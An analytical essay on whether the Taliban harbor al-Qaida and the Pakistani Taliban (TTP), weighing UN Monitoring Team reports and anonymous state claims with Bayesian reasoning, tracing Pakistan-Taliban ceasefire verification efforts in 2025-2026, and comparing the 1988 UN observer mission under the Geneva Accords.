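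The February 2026 report covered late June to mid-December 2025, so much of it must rest on the same evidence. Its most quoted finding is that no member state supported the Taliban's claim. This is weaker than it sounds, because most UN members have little or no intelligence on Afghanistan, and a state that sends the Team nothing also counts as not supporting the claim. Still, even Russia, which has formally recognized the Taliban government, evidently did not support the claim.

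That report placed Osama Mahmoud, the leader of al-Qaida's South Asian branch, and his deputy, Yahya Ghauri, in Kabul, and the branch's media cell in the western city of Herat. Two months earlier the Team had placed Ghauri in Barmal, a district on the Pakistani border. He may have moved, or the Team may have relied on a different state's information. The United States offers $10 million for information about Mahmoud and $5 million for information about Ghauri, according to Radio Azadi's *طالبان از فعالیت گروههای مسلح در افغانستان حمایت میکند*. If both men live in Kabul, the Taliban are sheltering people the United States is looking for.

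By August 2026 the Team saw a weaker al-Qaida leadership and a stronger South Asian branch. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* summarizes the finding that the leaders were marginalized and their capability for attacks abroad was unclear. Business Today's *UN links Delhi's Red Fort blast that killed 11* quotes a passage on the South Asian branch, which had built logistics and financial networks and was working in "decentralised small, scattered cells". Such cells do not need a camp that a satellite could photograph. The Taliban supported the TTP while still publicly denying that they harbored anyone, and one member state reported that al-Qaida trainers in Afghanistan had trained TTP fighters, according to BolNews' *UN Report*.

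The latest report came out on 3 December 2026. It again describes the Taliban as firmly in control with a united leadership, Pajhwok Afghan News' *UN* (2026) reported, which makes it no easier than before for the Taliban to plead weakness. A Persian-language account, Afghan Paper's *شورای امنیت* (2026), gives the al-Qaida findings in more detail. One member state estimated that al-Qaida had no more than 100 people in Afghanistan, 15 of them Arabs, scattered over different areas, and that the Taliban had made them stay in their homes. The Team named Hamza al-Ghamdi as the most senior member in the country, and Mahmoud and his deputy were still in Kabul.

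If that state is right, the Taliban are both restraining al-Qaida and hosting it, which would keep one of their Doha commitments and probably break another. But men confined to their homes could not have run the training courses for the TTP that a state reported in August. Either that report was wrong, or the confinement is looser than it sounds, or it began after the training.

The Team also tried to check one claim itself. A member state had given it the locations of suspected training camps, and the Team reviewed several years of satellite images of the sites. It saw construction that did not look civilian and that terrorist groups might be using, but it concluded that the images and its other information were not enough to confirm what the sites were for. It is still investigating. The Taliban also train their own soldiers, and their recruits look the same as other groups' recruits in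 satellite images.

These findings have had few consequences for the Taliban so far. In February 2026 the Council kept in force the measures it laid out in 2015, and sanctioned ministers still travel. Between May 2024 and November 2025 the Taliban committee approved 38 requests to exempt them from the travel ban. Nine were for the foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, and three were for Sirajuddin Haqqani, the interior minister whose aide reportedly owned the house where al-Qaida's leader died. The Team complained that requests regularly reached the committee during or after the trip.

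### The 250 police recruits

The Turkistan Islamic Party, also called the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, is a mostly Uyghur group that wants to end Chinese rule in Xinjiang. In the UN Security Council report of February 2026, the Monitoring Team wrote that about 250 of the group's members "were reported to have joined Taliban police forces in 2025". The Team did not say who had reported this, although in the previous sentence it attributed a separate claim, about the group's income from poppies and mining, to one member state.

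Radio Azadi then told its audience that the United Nations had announced the figure. In December 2026 the Team repeated it, this time attributing it to one member state, by Afghan Paper's account. The summary of *UN Report Finds Al-Qaeda and Other Militant Groups Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026) again credits it only to a UN report. As far as the published record shows, the figure comes from a single unnamed government, and the second UN report did not add another source.

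Claims about the November 2025 car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort also became more definite. The Team first mentioned a reported link to Jaish-i-Mohammed, a Pakistani militant group. In August, in the passage Business Today quotes, it wrote that the attack "was initially attributed to" al-Qaida's South Asian branch. BolNews reported this as a formal link.

The text does not identify the source of the claim about the police recruits. China has the most obvious interest in the claim, but several of Afghanistan's neighbors also fear the group. According to Afghan Paper, states disagree about how capable the group is.

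Even if the number is right, the Taliban's motive is unclear. They may be putting armed foreigners on a payroll to keep them busy and under orders, or they may be rewarding old allies and giving them legal cover. The December 2025 report describes a similar case, in which the Taliban reportedly hired fighters from Jamaat Ansarullah, a group that wants to destabilize Tajikistan, for $200 to $300 a month and gave 18 of its members Afghan passports. Amu TV reported the Team's view that the Taliban wanted such men for their combat experience and that taking them in raised concerns about infiltration. None of this clearly breaches the Doha Agreement, which protects only the United States and its allies.

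The passports are better evidence than the head count. A border guard who stops one of these men can check his passport's number and show the document to other governments, but nobody outside the Taliban's interior ministry can count the Uyghurs on its payroll.

### Three complaints about the reports

In an early February 2026 statement reported by Radio Azadi, Taliban spokesman Zabihullah Mujahid called the UN's concerns about Afghanistan baseless. He argued that they arise because Afghanistan is not present to give its own evidence, and that certain countries use its absence to spread propaganda. On this view, the Team presents the claims of hostile intelligence services as the UN's own.

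There is some truth to this. Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, chaired the Taliban committee in December 2025 and signed the letter that sent the Team's report to the Council. Two months earlier, Pakistan had reportedly carried out air strikes in Afghanistan over TTP attacks. In the February debate, China, which is on fairly good terms with the Taliban, also asked the Team to stay impartial.

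However, the chair forwards the report but does not write it, and the contents do not read like Pakistani propaganda. The Team credited the Taliban with suppressing Islamic State, holding down poppy cultivation and curbing al-Qaida's activities abroad. It also included one state's claim that Jaish-i-Mohammed was behind a series of attacks, alongside another's that the group was defunct. The Taliban had chances to answer when they met the Team twice in the period of the December 2025 report, though their own ministry's doubts about visas meant that only two visitors could attend the second meeting. If they have evidence that al-Qaida has gone, the obvious way to present it would be to invite the whole Team and let it choose where to go.

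American intelligence agencies raised a different doubt, about the size of al-Qaida in Afghanistan. In August 2022, soon after the strike on al-Qaida's leader, US officials released an assessment that the group had not rebuilt itself in Afghanistan and had fewer than a dozen core members there. In September 2023 Christine Abizaid, who ran the US National Counterterrorism Center, said al-Qaida was at its "historical nadir" in Afghanistan and Pakistan. A few months earlier, the Team had reported that the group had 30 to 60 senior figures in Afghanistan and about 400 fighters.

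Part of the gap comes from different definitions of membership. American analysts may use "core member" to mean a veteran of the organization, while the Team's larger figure includes ordinary fighters. The Team warns that people can be aligned with more than one group and that its figures have a margin of error.

Each side also had a weakness. The Americans had found Zawahiri, so they probably knew al-Qaida's leaders in Kabul better than anyone. But they had lost most of their sources on the ground in 2021, and the administration that released the low number was defending its decision to withdraw. The Team drew on information from states nearer to Afghanistan, some of which want the world to worry more about the Taliban.

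The December 2026 figure of at most 100 people, including 15 Arabs, is closer to the American assessment than the Team's 2023 figure was. But it comes from one state, and Afghan Paper's account does not make clear whether the figure includes the South Asian branch. If it does not, adding the 200 to 300 members that states estimated in 2025 would bring the total back to between 300 and 400.

Other critics think official counts, including the UN's, are too low. Writers at the Long War Journal have argued this for years, with some historical support. In October 2015, American and Afghan forces raided an al-Qaida camp in Kandahar province that covered about 30 square miles. Until then, US officials had estimated that the group had only 50 to 100 members in the whole country. If US agencies could miss the camp with thousands of troops in Afghanistan, agencies without troops there could presumably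 miss much more.

The Team's own admissions support these critics. It assesses that al-Qaida trains and advises other groups, so a count of al-Qaida's members would understate what it contributes. Afghan Paper reports that the Team also received little information on the Haqqani network and asked the committee to write to every member state for more. The Haqqanis are al-Qaida's closest allies in Afghanistan, so the Team knows least about the people most likely to be hiding al-Qaida members. A low count from outside is therefore weak evidence that the true number is low, though these gaps don't show that it is high.

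### Weighing a source with no name

A reader who cannot question a source can still ask how likely that source would have been to make the same claim if it were false. Bayes' rule, used earlier for searches that find nothing, can also be written in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds on the claim about the 250 police recruits. A government that wants the Taliban isolated might make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.6. A government with nothing to gain might make the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and only 0.05 if it were false. That ratio of 12 raises the reader's probability to about 0.92. The wording is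 the same in both cases, so the claim is much harder to assess when the source isn't named.

The same test applies to the Taliban's denials. The Taliban would deny harboring al-Qaida whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a denial should hardly change anyone's view.

Agreement among states helps only if they have separate sources. If three hostile governments each found out about the recruits independently, and each report had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the reader's probability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.77. If two of them had heard it from the third, it should rise only to 0.6. The Team noted a "general consistency of analysis" among the states that replied in 2025, but intelligence services trade reports with one another, and readers can seldom tell from the published text whether three states had separate sources or shared one. The Team could help without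 exposing anyone by stating, for each important claim, how many states made it and whether any of them had collected the evidence itself.

A state's claims deserve more weight when they go against its interests. China wants the Council to adjust the sanctions to reflect Taliban rule, and Russia has recognized the Taliban government. Both would find it convenient if the Taliban's denials were true. Yet in the February 2026 debate, China's delegate said that the Afghan government must work to eradicate terrorist forces on its soil, and Russia's delegate welcomed the resolution's language on the threat from Islamic State and other terrorist groups in Afghanistan. China has its own reasons to stress the Uyghur fighters, so its claims about them deserve somewhat less weight.

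By this reckoning, the Team's central finding, that al-Qaida lives in Afghanistan with the Taliban's consent, is well supported. Many states with opposed interests report it or decline to dispute it, the Team names particular men in particular cities, and in 2022 the Americans found al-Qaida's leader living there under such an arrangement. The Team's figures have much less support, because they depend on definitions and sometimes on one government's estimate. On these assumptions, the claim of 250 recruits has a chance of being true that is not much better than even, and it remains only a possibility until a defector, a payroll record or a second state with its own source confirms it.

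## Pakistan's demand for proof from Kabul, 2025 to 2026

The 2020 Doha Agreement protects only the United States and its allies, so Pakistan has had to seek its own promise from the Taliban to stop the TTP from attacking it from Afghanistan. TTP attacks in Pakistan rose from 118 in 2022 to 838 in 2025, according to counts by the conflict-data project ACLED cited in Khaama Press' *Pakistan Arrests Former Afghan Soldier Over Suicide Attack Plot*. Since a short border war in October 2025, Pakistan has insisted that any promise come with proof. The two governments soon agreed in principle to verification, but by December 2026 they had still not agreed who would do it or how.

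### The October 2025 ceasefire

On 9 October 2025 Pakistan bombed Kabul in an attempt to kill the TTP's leader, Noor Wali Mehsud, who later appeared alive in a video. The border fighting that followed lasted days, killed dozens of people, and was the worst since the Taliban took power. Qatar and Türkiye mediated a ceasefire in Doha on the weekend of 18 and 19 October. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said all four governments signed a written agreement.

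TRT World reported that the two sides immediately described the agreement differently. Asif said that "anything coming from Afghanistan" would violate it and that "everything hinges on this one clause". The Taliban's spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, said that neither country would take hostile action against the other and that groups fighting the Pakistani government would receive no support. He added that such statements about the agreement were not a joint declaration.

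Under Asif's version, the Taliban are in breach if TTP fighters cross the border and kill soldiers, even if the Taliban tried to stop them. Mujahid's version puts them in breach only if they helped the fighters. Investigators can often establish from bodies, phones and drone footage that attackers crossed the border, but it is much harder to prove that the Taliban helped them.

### The mechanism promised in Istanbul

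Asif said that the next round of talks, in Istanbul from 25 October, would work out how to enforce the ceasefire. The talks soon stalled over Pakistan's complaint that armed groups were operating from Afghan soil. On 29 October Pakistan's information minister, Attaullah Tarar, announced that the talks had failed. The mediators brought both delegations back, and on 30 October the Turkish foreign ministry released a joint statement. Under the statement, as quoted in Pakistan Today (2025), the parties would set up a "monitoring and verification mechanism" to keep the peace and "impose penalties on the violating party". They left the details to a meeting of senior officials on 6 November.

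A working mechanism would have needed a judge, a definition of a violation, a penalty and people to collect evidence, but the statement settled only that there would be penalties.

A few days later, Tarar described the mechanism as an extra forum where Pakistan could present evidence, with joint verification of terrorist incidents, according to Pakistan Today. Joint verification is feasible for an attack inside Pakistan, because Pakistan controls the scene and could let Turkish or Qatari investigators examine it. Tracing the attackers to a house in eastern Afghanistan would require investigators to travel there with the Taliban's permission. The frontier is about 2,600 kilometers long, so monitors would mostly rely on tips from one side or the other to decide where to go. There is a precedent in the observers the UN sent to the region to check promises that Pakistan and Afghanistan made in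 the 1988 Geneva Accords.

Tarar also spoke of third-party oversight, presumably by Türkiye and Qatar, but the statement did not specify who would judge compliance. If Pakistan and the Taliban had to agree on each finding, the accused side could block it. If the mediators decided alone, one side would probably call them biased. Türkiye and Qatar are both close partners of Pakistan, and Qatar also hosted the Taliban's talks with the Americans.

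The two sides would also have had to choose between Asif's and Mujahid's definitions of a violation, and even Asif's leaves hard cases. Tarar said in November 2025 that Mehsud had plotted a suicide attack in Islamabad that killed 12 people. If Mehsud gave the order from Afghanistan but the bomber was a Pakistani who had never left the country, it is unclear whether the attack "came from" Afghanistan. The parties would also need a list of groups, because a Taliban promise about the TTP alone would not cover attacks by others. In September 2026, for example, a faction led by Hafiz Gul Bahadur, which is separate from the TTP, claimed an assault on a police compound that killed 23 people, according to Arab News' *Pakistan rejects Afghan claim it sent fighters across border into Afghanistan*.

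The penalty clause applied to any violating party, so in principle it covered Pakistani air strikes too, but it did not specify the penalty or who would impose it. The parties could have agreed, for example, that Pakistan would close a border crossing for a fixed time after each confirmed attack. Unlike an air strike, a closure could be reversed once the Taliban acted. When an interviewer asked Tarar whether Pakistan would still answer attacks with force, he said it depended on the circumstances.

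### Why the November talks failed

The negotiations ended without a long-term deal because the Taliban would not commit in writing to act against the militants Pakistan wanted, according to Geo News' *'Not enough,' DPM Dar says Afghan Taliban jailed hundreds of TTP militants* (2025). Geo is a Pakistani channel, and the Taliban's account of the talks may differ. But the explanation is plausible, because a written promise to act against named men in Afghanistan would have contradicted the Taliban's claim that no such men were there.

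The two sides also failed to agree on handovers, which are normally the easiest kind of pledge to check. After reports that the Taliban had offered to hand over terrorism suspects, Tarar said Pakistan had rejected the proposal. He accused the Taliban of distorting the facts and said Pakistan had itself proposed a handover at a border post. By late November, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was saying that Pakistan had asked the Taliban to hand over TTP members or move them away from the border. Both sides would have learned more from a single trial handover observed by Qatari officials than from arguing about who had offered what.

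The monitoring mechanism seems never to have begun operating. On 16 October 2026, almost a year after the Istanbul statement, Pakistan's foreign ministry was still saying that any new talks must produce a verifiable way to stop armed groups operating from Afghan soil, according to AhlulBayt News Agency's Persian service. The ministry probably would not have asked for this if monitors had already been working.

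### War, then three demands in Urumqi

In late February 2026 Pakistan launched a military operation, Ghazab lil-Haq, against what it called terrorist hideouts in Afghanistan. In March one of its air strikes hit a Kabul hospital and killed more than 100 people, according to the UN. Pakistan said it had aimed at military installations and TTP infrastructure. The UN mission in Afghanistan documented 769 civilian deaths and injuries from cross-border violence between January and March, and another 399 between April and June. According to Saraf's *A force Pakistan can't nail*, the mission attributed all 399 to Pakistani forces.

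China brought Pakistan and the Taliban together in Urumqi from 1 to 7 April. Pakistan demanded that the Taliban declare the TTP a terrorist organization, dismantle its infrastructure and provide verifiable proof of having done so, according to a Pakistani newspaper report summarized in Millennium Post's *Declare TTP terrorist body, Pak tells Taliban*. The delegations also discussed a framework that combined a ceasefire and counterterrorism assurances with secure trade routes.

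Anyone could verify a declaration by reading it, but it would not disarm any fighters. It would matter because it would be politically difficult for the Taliban, whose supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, has the TTP's sworn allegiance. Dismantling the infrastructure would matter much more but be far harder to confirm, since much of it may be ordinary houses, seminaries and the phones of men who arrange money and guides.

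To prove that they had dismantled the TTP's camps, the Taliban would have to admit that the camps had existed, and they seem well aware of this. When reports spread in May that they were moving TTP leaders out of Kabul, a senior Taliban official told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that Pakistan was playing "mind games". He said Pakistan was trying to make it look as if the Taliban accepted that the TTP was in Afghanistan and were expelling it.

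Pakistan could avoid part of this problem by asking for access instead of a confession. If it named 20 sites and Chinese or Turkish officials visited them at short notice, the Taliban could keep saying there was nothing to find. But Pakistan bombs places in Afghanistan, and the Taliban would worry that it might use the visits to choose targets. The mediators would need to withhold exact locations and photographs from both sides' air forces, and Pakistan would have to promise not to strike any site on the list.

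### Mediators with interests of their own

The Urumqi talks brought a pause. By May Pakistan had halted its air strikes, although sporadic cross-border attacks continued, according to RFE/RL's *Pakistani Taliban Ordered To Relocate Inside Afghanistan, Sources Say*. Türkiye's intelligence chief visited Kabul, Kandahar and Islamabad in mid-September, but Pakistan was bombing Afghanistan again by the end of the month. On 1 October it struck two provinces and said it had killed 22 terrorists. The Taliban said nine civilians were killed, while the UN mission confirmed at least ten, most of them children.

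With no agreed judge, Pakistan decided for itself who was responsible for each attack and chose the penalty. Afghan civilians paid part of it.

On 5 October Russia hosted the Moscow Format, a regional meeting on Afghanistan, which ended without a joint statement. AhlulBayt News Agency reported that, according to Pakistan's foreign ministry, the Taliban had refused wording on armed groups in Afghanistan similar to that in the previous year's statement. If that is accurate, the Taliban had become less willing to sign even a general sentence about the problem, perhaps because a year of air strikes had made any concession to Pakistan look like surrender.

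Russia's interior minister then visited Islamabad and reportedly proposed that both sides stop cross-border strikes. Korybko's *What Could A Russian-Mediated Afghan-Pakistani De-Escalation Deal Look Like?* cites a later RFE/RL report that Pakistan had carried out no air strikes since the minister arrived on 12 October. Fighting on the ground continued. According to ETV Bharat's *Several Afghan Taliban Personnel killed In Alleged Retaliatory Action Along Border* (2026), Pakistani officials said on 17 October that their forces had destroyed a Taliban base camp after the Taliban opened fire to help militants cross the border.

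Russia would make an awkward judge. It recognizes the Taliban government and signed a military-technical agreement with it in May 2026, the terms of which are not public. *Russia And The Taliban Are Drawing Closer* (Khattak, 2026) reports that the Taliban's defense minister said the agreement was about repairing Russian-made equipment, but also that Pakistan would soon no longer dare to attack. Russia's main worry is Islamic State's Afghan branch, which the Taliban are fighting, so Russia would have an interest in overlooking evidence about the TTP if a finding of breach might weaken the Taliban.

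China is probably better placed, because it has influence over both sides and fears the Uyghur militants who also live under Taliban protection. But it too wants calm and open trade routes, which may matter more to it than an accurate account of where TTP commanders live.

The United States seems to have offered little more than encouragement. On 1 November Pakistan welcomed a statement by the US Secretary of State about dialogue and repeated that it needed verifiable measures against the TTP and the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan welcomes US mediation, urges Afghan Taliban to address security concerns* (2026). The day before, according to Khaama Press' *Taliban Says Pakistan Rejects Dialogue* (2026), Mujahid said that messages were still passing through mediators but accused Pakistan of rejecting dialogue.

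On 1 December Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif met President Vladimir Putin in Moscow. Their joint statement called for "immediate and practical measures" to stop terrorist groups from using Afghan soil, Arab News reported in *Pakistan, Russia pledge counterterrorism cooperation, oppose militant use of Afghan soil*. Korybko points out in *Analyzing The Anti-Terrorist & Afghan Aspects Of The Russian-Pakistani Joint Statement* that the statement did not name the TTP or endorse Pakistan's claim that the Taliban support the group. Neither leader named anyone to check whether the measures were taken.

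### Kabul's position

The Taliban deny sheltering the TTP and say they let nobody use Afghan territory against another country. They call the violence an internal Pakistani problem. In 2023 Mujahid said the Taliban could help Pakistan only within their capacity and that guarding Pakistan's borders was Pakistan's responsibility.

The TTP formed in Pakistan in 2007, long before the Taliban returned to power, and it fights over how Pakistan is governed. Pakistan would still have an insurgency if every TTP member left Afghanistan. A report in Stringer Asia summarized this as "sanctuary is not origin", according to IANS's *TTP is Pakistani movement rooted in its territory, political history* (2026). According to the same report, however, the group has a substantial presence in Afghanistan. The TTP's Pakistani roots may explain why it exists, but they do not show that the Taliban keep it from using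 Afghan soil.

The Taliban's denial that the TTP is present in Afghanistan is much weaker. The UN Monitoring Team reported in February 2026 that no member state supports it. The Taliban also arranged peace talks between Pakistan and the TTP in 2022, which they could hardly have done without close contact with the group's leaders. Pakistani officials say the Taliban have repeatedly told them of arrests. Detaining hundreds of TTP members would be consistent with a claim not to host the group, but not with a claim that it has no members in the country. Most accounts of these arrests come from Pakistani officials, however, so a skeptic could doubt that the Taliban ever reported them.

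The Taliban also accuse Pakistan of harboring their enemies. Their defense ministry said that fighters had crossed from Pakistan into Nuristan province, and that the Taliban had killed 28 and captured 32. It said most were former Afghan soldiers whom Pakistani intelligence had recruited with promises of asylum and high pay, and that Islamic State men had come with Pakistani help. Pakistan rejected the claim on 27 September 2026, saying the Taliban had supplied no identities, documents, communications, forensic evidence or independent verification, and it dismissed a video as staged.

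Pakistan's five tests are a sensible list of what an accuser should produce, but its own public evidence often falls short of them. In November Pakistani police showed reporters a recorded statement in which Hikmatullah, a former Afghan soldier, said he had prepared a suicide bomber in the Afghan city of Jalalabad. No independent party had verified the allegations, and a statement made in custody is weak evidence in either country. A mechanism that applied the five tests to both governments would be fair to the Taliban, and they would have more reason to join it if it also examined Nuristan.

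Tarar also weakened Pakistan's case by calling the Taliban a "fractured regime" in which not every group was under central command. If he was right, penalties on the leadership would do little to stop some of the attacks, and Pakistan would need evidence about particular commanders.

### Arrests, relocations and warnings

Pakistan's demand for proof is partly a response to earlier promises. In September 2023 the Taliban told Pakistani officials that they had arrested 200 TTP members returning from a raid in Pakistan's Chitral district and were moving others away from the border. A Pakistani official said it was necessary to wait and see, according to VOA's *Taliban Arrest 200 Anti-Pakistan Militants in Afghanistan* (2023). Two years later, ACLED's count of TTP attacks was at its highest. The arrests may have prevented some attacks, but they did not stop the campaign.

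A host may comply only cosmetically, taking steps visible enough to earn it credit while leaving the harbored actor able to fight. Serious and cosmetic crackdowns can both begin with a few arrests and a stern speech, so outsiders cannot tell much from the first announcement. They need evidence that would be hard for the host to fake, and they usually need to keep looking for months.

#### The detentions

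In November 2025 Dar said the Taliban had told him they had detained hundreds of TTP members, and that their foreign minister had invited Pakistan to send a delegation to verify the detentions. Dar called the detentions "not enough". He may have been right, but the invitation was worth testing because prisoners are among the few things in this dispute that outsiders can count.

A year later, *Taliban feel weight of Pakistan's pressure* (Yousaf, 2026) reported that Pakistani sources had confirmed new detentions. One source said Pakistan was not sure whether these were "permanent or just an eyewash", and that it wanted the Taliban to treat the TTP as they treat their other opponents. The Taliban generally kill or imprison the Islamic State members they catch, so outsiders can compare this with how they treat TTP detainees. If TTP detainees live in guesthouses with their phones while Islamic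 State prisoners are held in cells, the Taliban are probably protecting the TTP.

To test a claim of detention, visitors would need a list of names, private interviews and a way to confirm identities. Most TTP members are Pakistani, so Pakistan's national identity database may hold their fingerprints. The visitors would also have to return, but they could check only a sample of the prisoners as long as they chose the names themselves. Suppose the Taliban list 200 detainees, and the visitors come back without warning three months later and ask to see 20 of them, picked at random. If the Taliban had quietly released 20 of the 200, there would be about an 89 percent chance that at least one of the prisoners the visitors asked to see was missing.

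Even a perfect check would show only that these men were in prison. The Taliban could hold 200 foot soldiers and leave every commander free. The list should therefore include people Pakistan has already named, and the visitors should ask what happened to any of them who are not on it.

#### The moves

The most detailed account of a relocation comes from two TTP members who spoke anonymously to RFE/RL in May 2026. They said that after the Urumqi talks, senior and mid-ranking commanders received orders to move from their homes in Kabul to a place south of the capital, and that some had already gone, along with Uyghur militants and members of al-Qaida. They also said the order had caused resentment in the TTP, which suggests that it was a burden on the commanders. But the two men may have had their own reasons for complaining, and the Taliban denied the story.

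Moving fighters away from the border can make raids harder, especially if their families move too, because the men then have homes far from the front. Moving commanders out of Kabul may not, since a place south of the capital may be no farther from Pakistan. The commanders may also be safer there than in Kabul, where Pakistan has already tried to kill their leader, so the Taliban might have ordered the same move to protect them.

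To check whether a relocation was real, outsiders could look for new housing and emptied compounds in satellite images and ask aid workers or local people who had arrived. They could also use intercepted calls to learn whether commanders still directed attacks from their new homes, and ask captured fighters where they had trained. Evidence that the Taliban had taken the relocated fighters' heavy weapons and stopped them from traveling would be especially strong. An empty house near the border would prove little, since its occupants could return in a day. In early September, Pakistan said Taliban measures against the TTP had had only limited impact, according to *Pakistan Welcomes China's Mediation but Says More Action Needed* (Rahmati, 2026).

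#### The supreme leader's warnings

In November 2026 Akhundzada made a rare three-day visit to Kabul and then traveled to Maidan Wardak province on the 19th. According to accounts circulated in Taliban messaging groups, he criticized fighters who left their areas for jihad without his permission, told officials to bring them back, and warned that such men could no longer claim to belong to the Taliban's Islamic Emirate. Pakistani officials thought this might be a good sign but withheld judgment until they saw action.

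The reported wording is narrower than Pakistan's demand. It seems to cover Afghan Taliban who join someone else's war, and it doesn't include an order for the TTP to stop fighting. It also covers only fighters who leave without permission, which Akhundzada could still grant. The best evidence of a real order would be the Taliban punishing commanders who ignored it. Outsiders might also see fewer Afghans among the fighters killed in attacks in Pakistan, but Pakistan would have to let someone else examine the bodies.

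A rival account comes from the Pakistani outlet Dispatch News Desk, whose *Hibatullah Akhundzada ordered reshuffle border forces, integrate TTP, BLA and Syrian fighters* (2026) claimed on 29 November that Akhundzada was bringing TTP members into the Taliban's own border forces. The report is unverified. If it is true, the TTP might appear to shrink while its fighters stayed near the frontier with uniforms and salaries. A count of self-identified TTP members would miss these fighters, and only their individual names would show where they had gone.

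#### Counting attacks

Pakistan could also judge the Taliban by whether attacks fall, which requires no access to Afghanistan. The Pakistan Institute for Conflict and Security Studies, a think tank in Islamabad, counted 225 militant attacks in Pakistan in September 2026, up from 199 in August and the most in any month for 12 years. These totals include attacks by several groups, and many attackers may never have been in Afghanistan.

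If a third of the September attacks, or 75, depended on bases in Afghanistan, and the Taliban then prevented half of those, the monthly total would fall by about 37. That is not much more than the rise of 26 between August and September, so even substantial restraint could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A fall of that size would be easier to see over a year, but by then Pakistan's own operations, the weather or a split in the TTP might explain it. A better measure would count only attacks by fighters whom investigators had traced to Afghanistan, but this would require joint investigations, which the two sides never set up.

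Pakistan has given the Taliban little reason to go beyond small steps. Its officials told Yousaf that the detentions might show that pressure was working, and that they had no immediate plans to change course until they saw "clear and verifiable action". They have said that more cooperation could lead to reopened crossings and restored trade, but have not published which step would earn which reward. If Pakistan offered to reopen one crossing after visitors had confirmed a first list of prisoners, the Taliban would gain from a modest but real measure, and Pakistan would find out whether the detentions were real without giving up much.

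## Observers and neighbors with a right to check: Pakistan 1988, Syria 1998, Iraq 2023

Since 2025 Pakistan has been asking the Taliban for the kind of verification it once had to accept itself. In 1988 Pakistan was the host state harboring Afghan rebels, and the government in Kabul wanted proof that Pakistan had stopped helping them. In 1998 Syria promised Turkey to keep out a Kurdish rebel leader, and in 2023 Iraq promised Iran to disarm several Kurdish groups and move them away from the border. Outsiders had some way to check each promise, but access alone did little to ensure compliance. Pakistan accepted the widest inspection rights, yet it seems to have ignored its pledge almost from the start.

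### Fifty officers for two countries

The Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan in December 1979 to prop up a friendly government against rebels known as the mujahideen. Pakistan sheltered the rebels and passed American weapons on to them. On 14 April 1988, after six years of UN mediation, Afghanistan and Pakistan signed the Geneva Accords, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors. The accords required half of the Soviet troops to leave by 15 August 1988 and the rest by the following February.

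Afghanistan and Pakistan also promised not to interfere in each other's affairs. The text of their agreement, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 April 1988 from the Secretary-General* (1988), lists 13 obligations. One is to prevent the "presence, harbouring, in camps and bases or otherwise" of groups that aim to cause unrest in the other country, as well as their training, financing and arming. This was stricter than anything the Taliban promised at Doha, and both governments had to complete any steps needed to comply by 15 May, a month after signing. Pakistan therefore had to close camps and depots that had supplied a war for eight years.

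The inspectors belonged to the UN Good Offices Mission in Afghanistan and Pakistan (UNGOMAP). A memorandum annexed to the accords, reprinted in DIPublico's *Geneva Agreements on Afghanistan*, sets out the mission's rules. Five officers would work from Kabul and five from Islamabad, and the mission could call in up to 40 more, normally within about 48 hours. The Secretary-General borrowed all 50 from UN operations in the Middle East, and they were in place before 15 May. They could move freely in both countries, take testimony, and inspect sites without waiting for a complaint.

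Other rules weakened the inspections. The mission had to tell the accused host government about any complaint immediately, so the host could know what the inspectors were looking for before they arrived. The host was also responsible for the inspectors' safety, which gave it a plausible reason to delay them. The mission sent confidential reports to the two governments and UN headquarters. The governments had to meet within 48 hours to discuss each report, but neither had to accept its findings, and the accords set no penalty for a violation.

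### Nearly 14 complaints a day

The Secretary-General's report of October 1989 counts 5,738 Afghan complaints and 1,116 Pakistani ones between May 1988 and the end of September 1989, or nearly 14 a day in total. Afghanistan complained of training camps and arms depots in Pakistan, of men and equipment crossing the border, and of rocket attacks on its cities. Pakistan complained of sabotage, air raids and Scud missiles. The mission had shrunk to 40 officers, half in each country. It had produced 76 reports, most covering many complaints, and it told both governments that it could not realistically investigate everything.

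The mission faced other obstacles besides the shortage of officers. The United Nations' *Situation concernant l'Afghanistan* (1989) reports that by February 1989 the mission had told both sides that most of their allegations lacked enough detail for a useful inquiry. Complaints often arrived long after the incident, the terrain was very rough, and fighting made some areas unsafe. The mission opened outposts in Peshawar and Quetta in November 1988 to reach sites faster. From April 1989 it also kept teams at three crossing points on the Pakistani side of the border, but six months later they were still there only during the day, and a supply convoy could avoid them by crossing at night or somewhere else.

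The mission seems never to have confirmed a violation by Pakistan. In September 1988 a US State Department spokesman said the observers "have not documented any violations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.N. Observers Aren’t Doing Afghan Duty*. More than a year later the Afghan foreign minister, Abdul Wakil, complained that they had not established "even a single instance" of a Pakistani violation, in a message attached to a letter from Afghanistan's UN ambassador, Noor (1989), *Letter dated 21 November 1989 from the Permanent Representative of Afghanistan*. Wakil predictably put part of the blame on Pakistani obstruction, but he is believable about the results because his government received every report and would surely have publicized a finding against Pakistan.

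Wakil was writing days after explosions at what he called a rebel arms depot near Peshawar, which he said killed more than 40 people. If he was right about the depot, inspectors had not confirmed its existence in 18 months of inspections before an accident exposed it.

Other evidence suggests that Pakistan never meant to comply. President Zia ul-Haq reportedly told President Reagan how Pakistan could sign the accords and keep supplying the rebels: "We'll just lie about it. That's what we've been doing for eight years." The quotation is second-hand, from the journalist Don Oberdorfer's history *The Turn* as quoted in Ibrahim's *Muslims Have the Right to Lie in a Good Cause*, a polemic about Islam that is otherwise of little use as a source.

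But the remark fits what Washington said openly. In a statement attached to the accords, the United States kept the right to arm "parties in Afghanistan" and offered restraint only if the Soviet Union showed restraint too. According to MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988), the Reagan administration used a vague understanding on this "symmetry" to persuade Pakistan to sign. Most of the American weapons had to pass through Pakistan, which had just promised to stop them, so the United States, one of the accords' two guarantors, wanted Pakistan to break its pledge.

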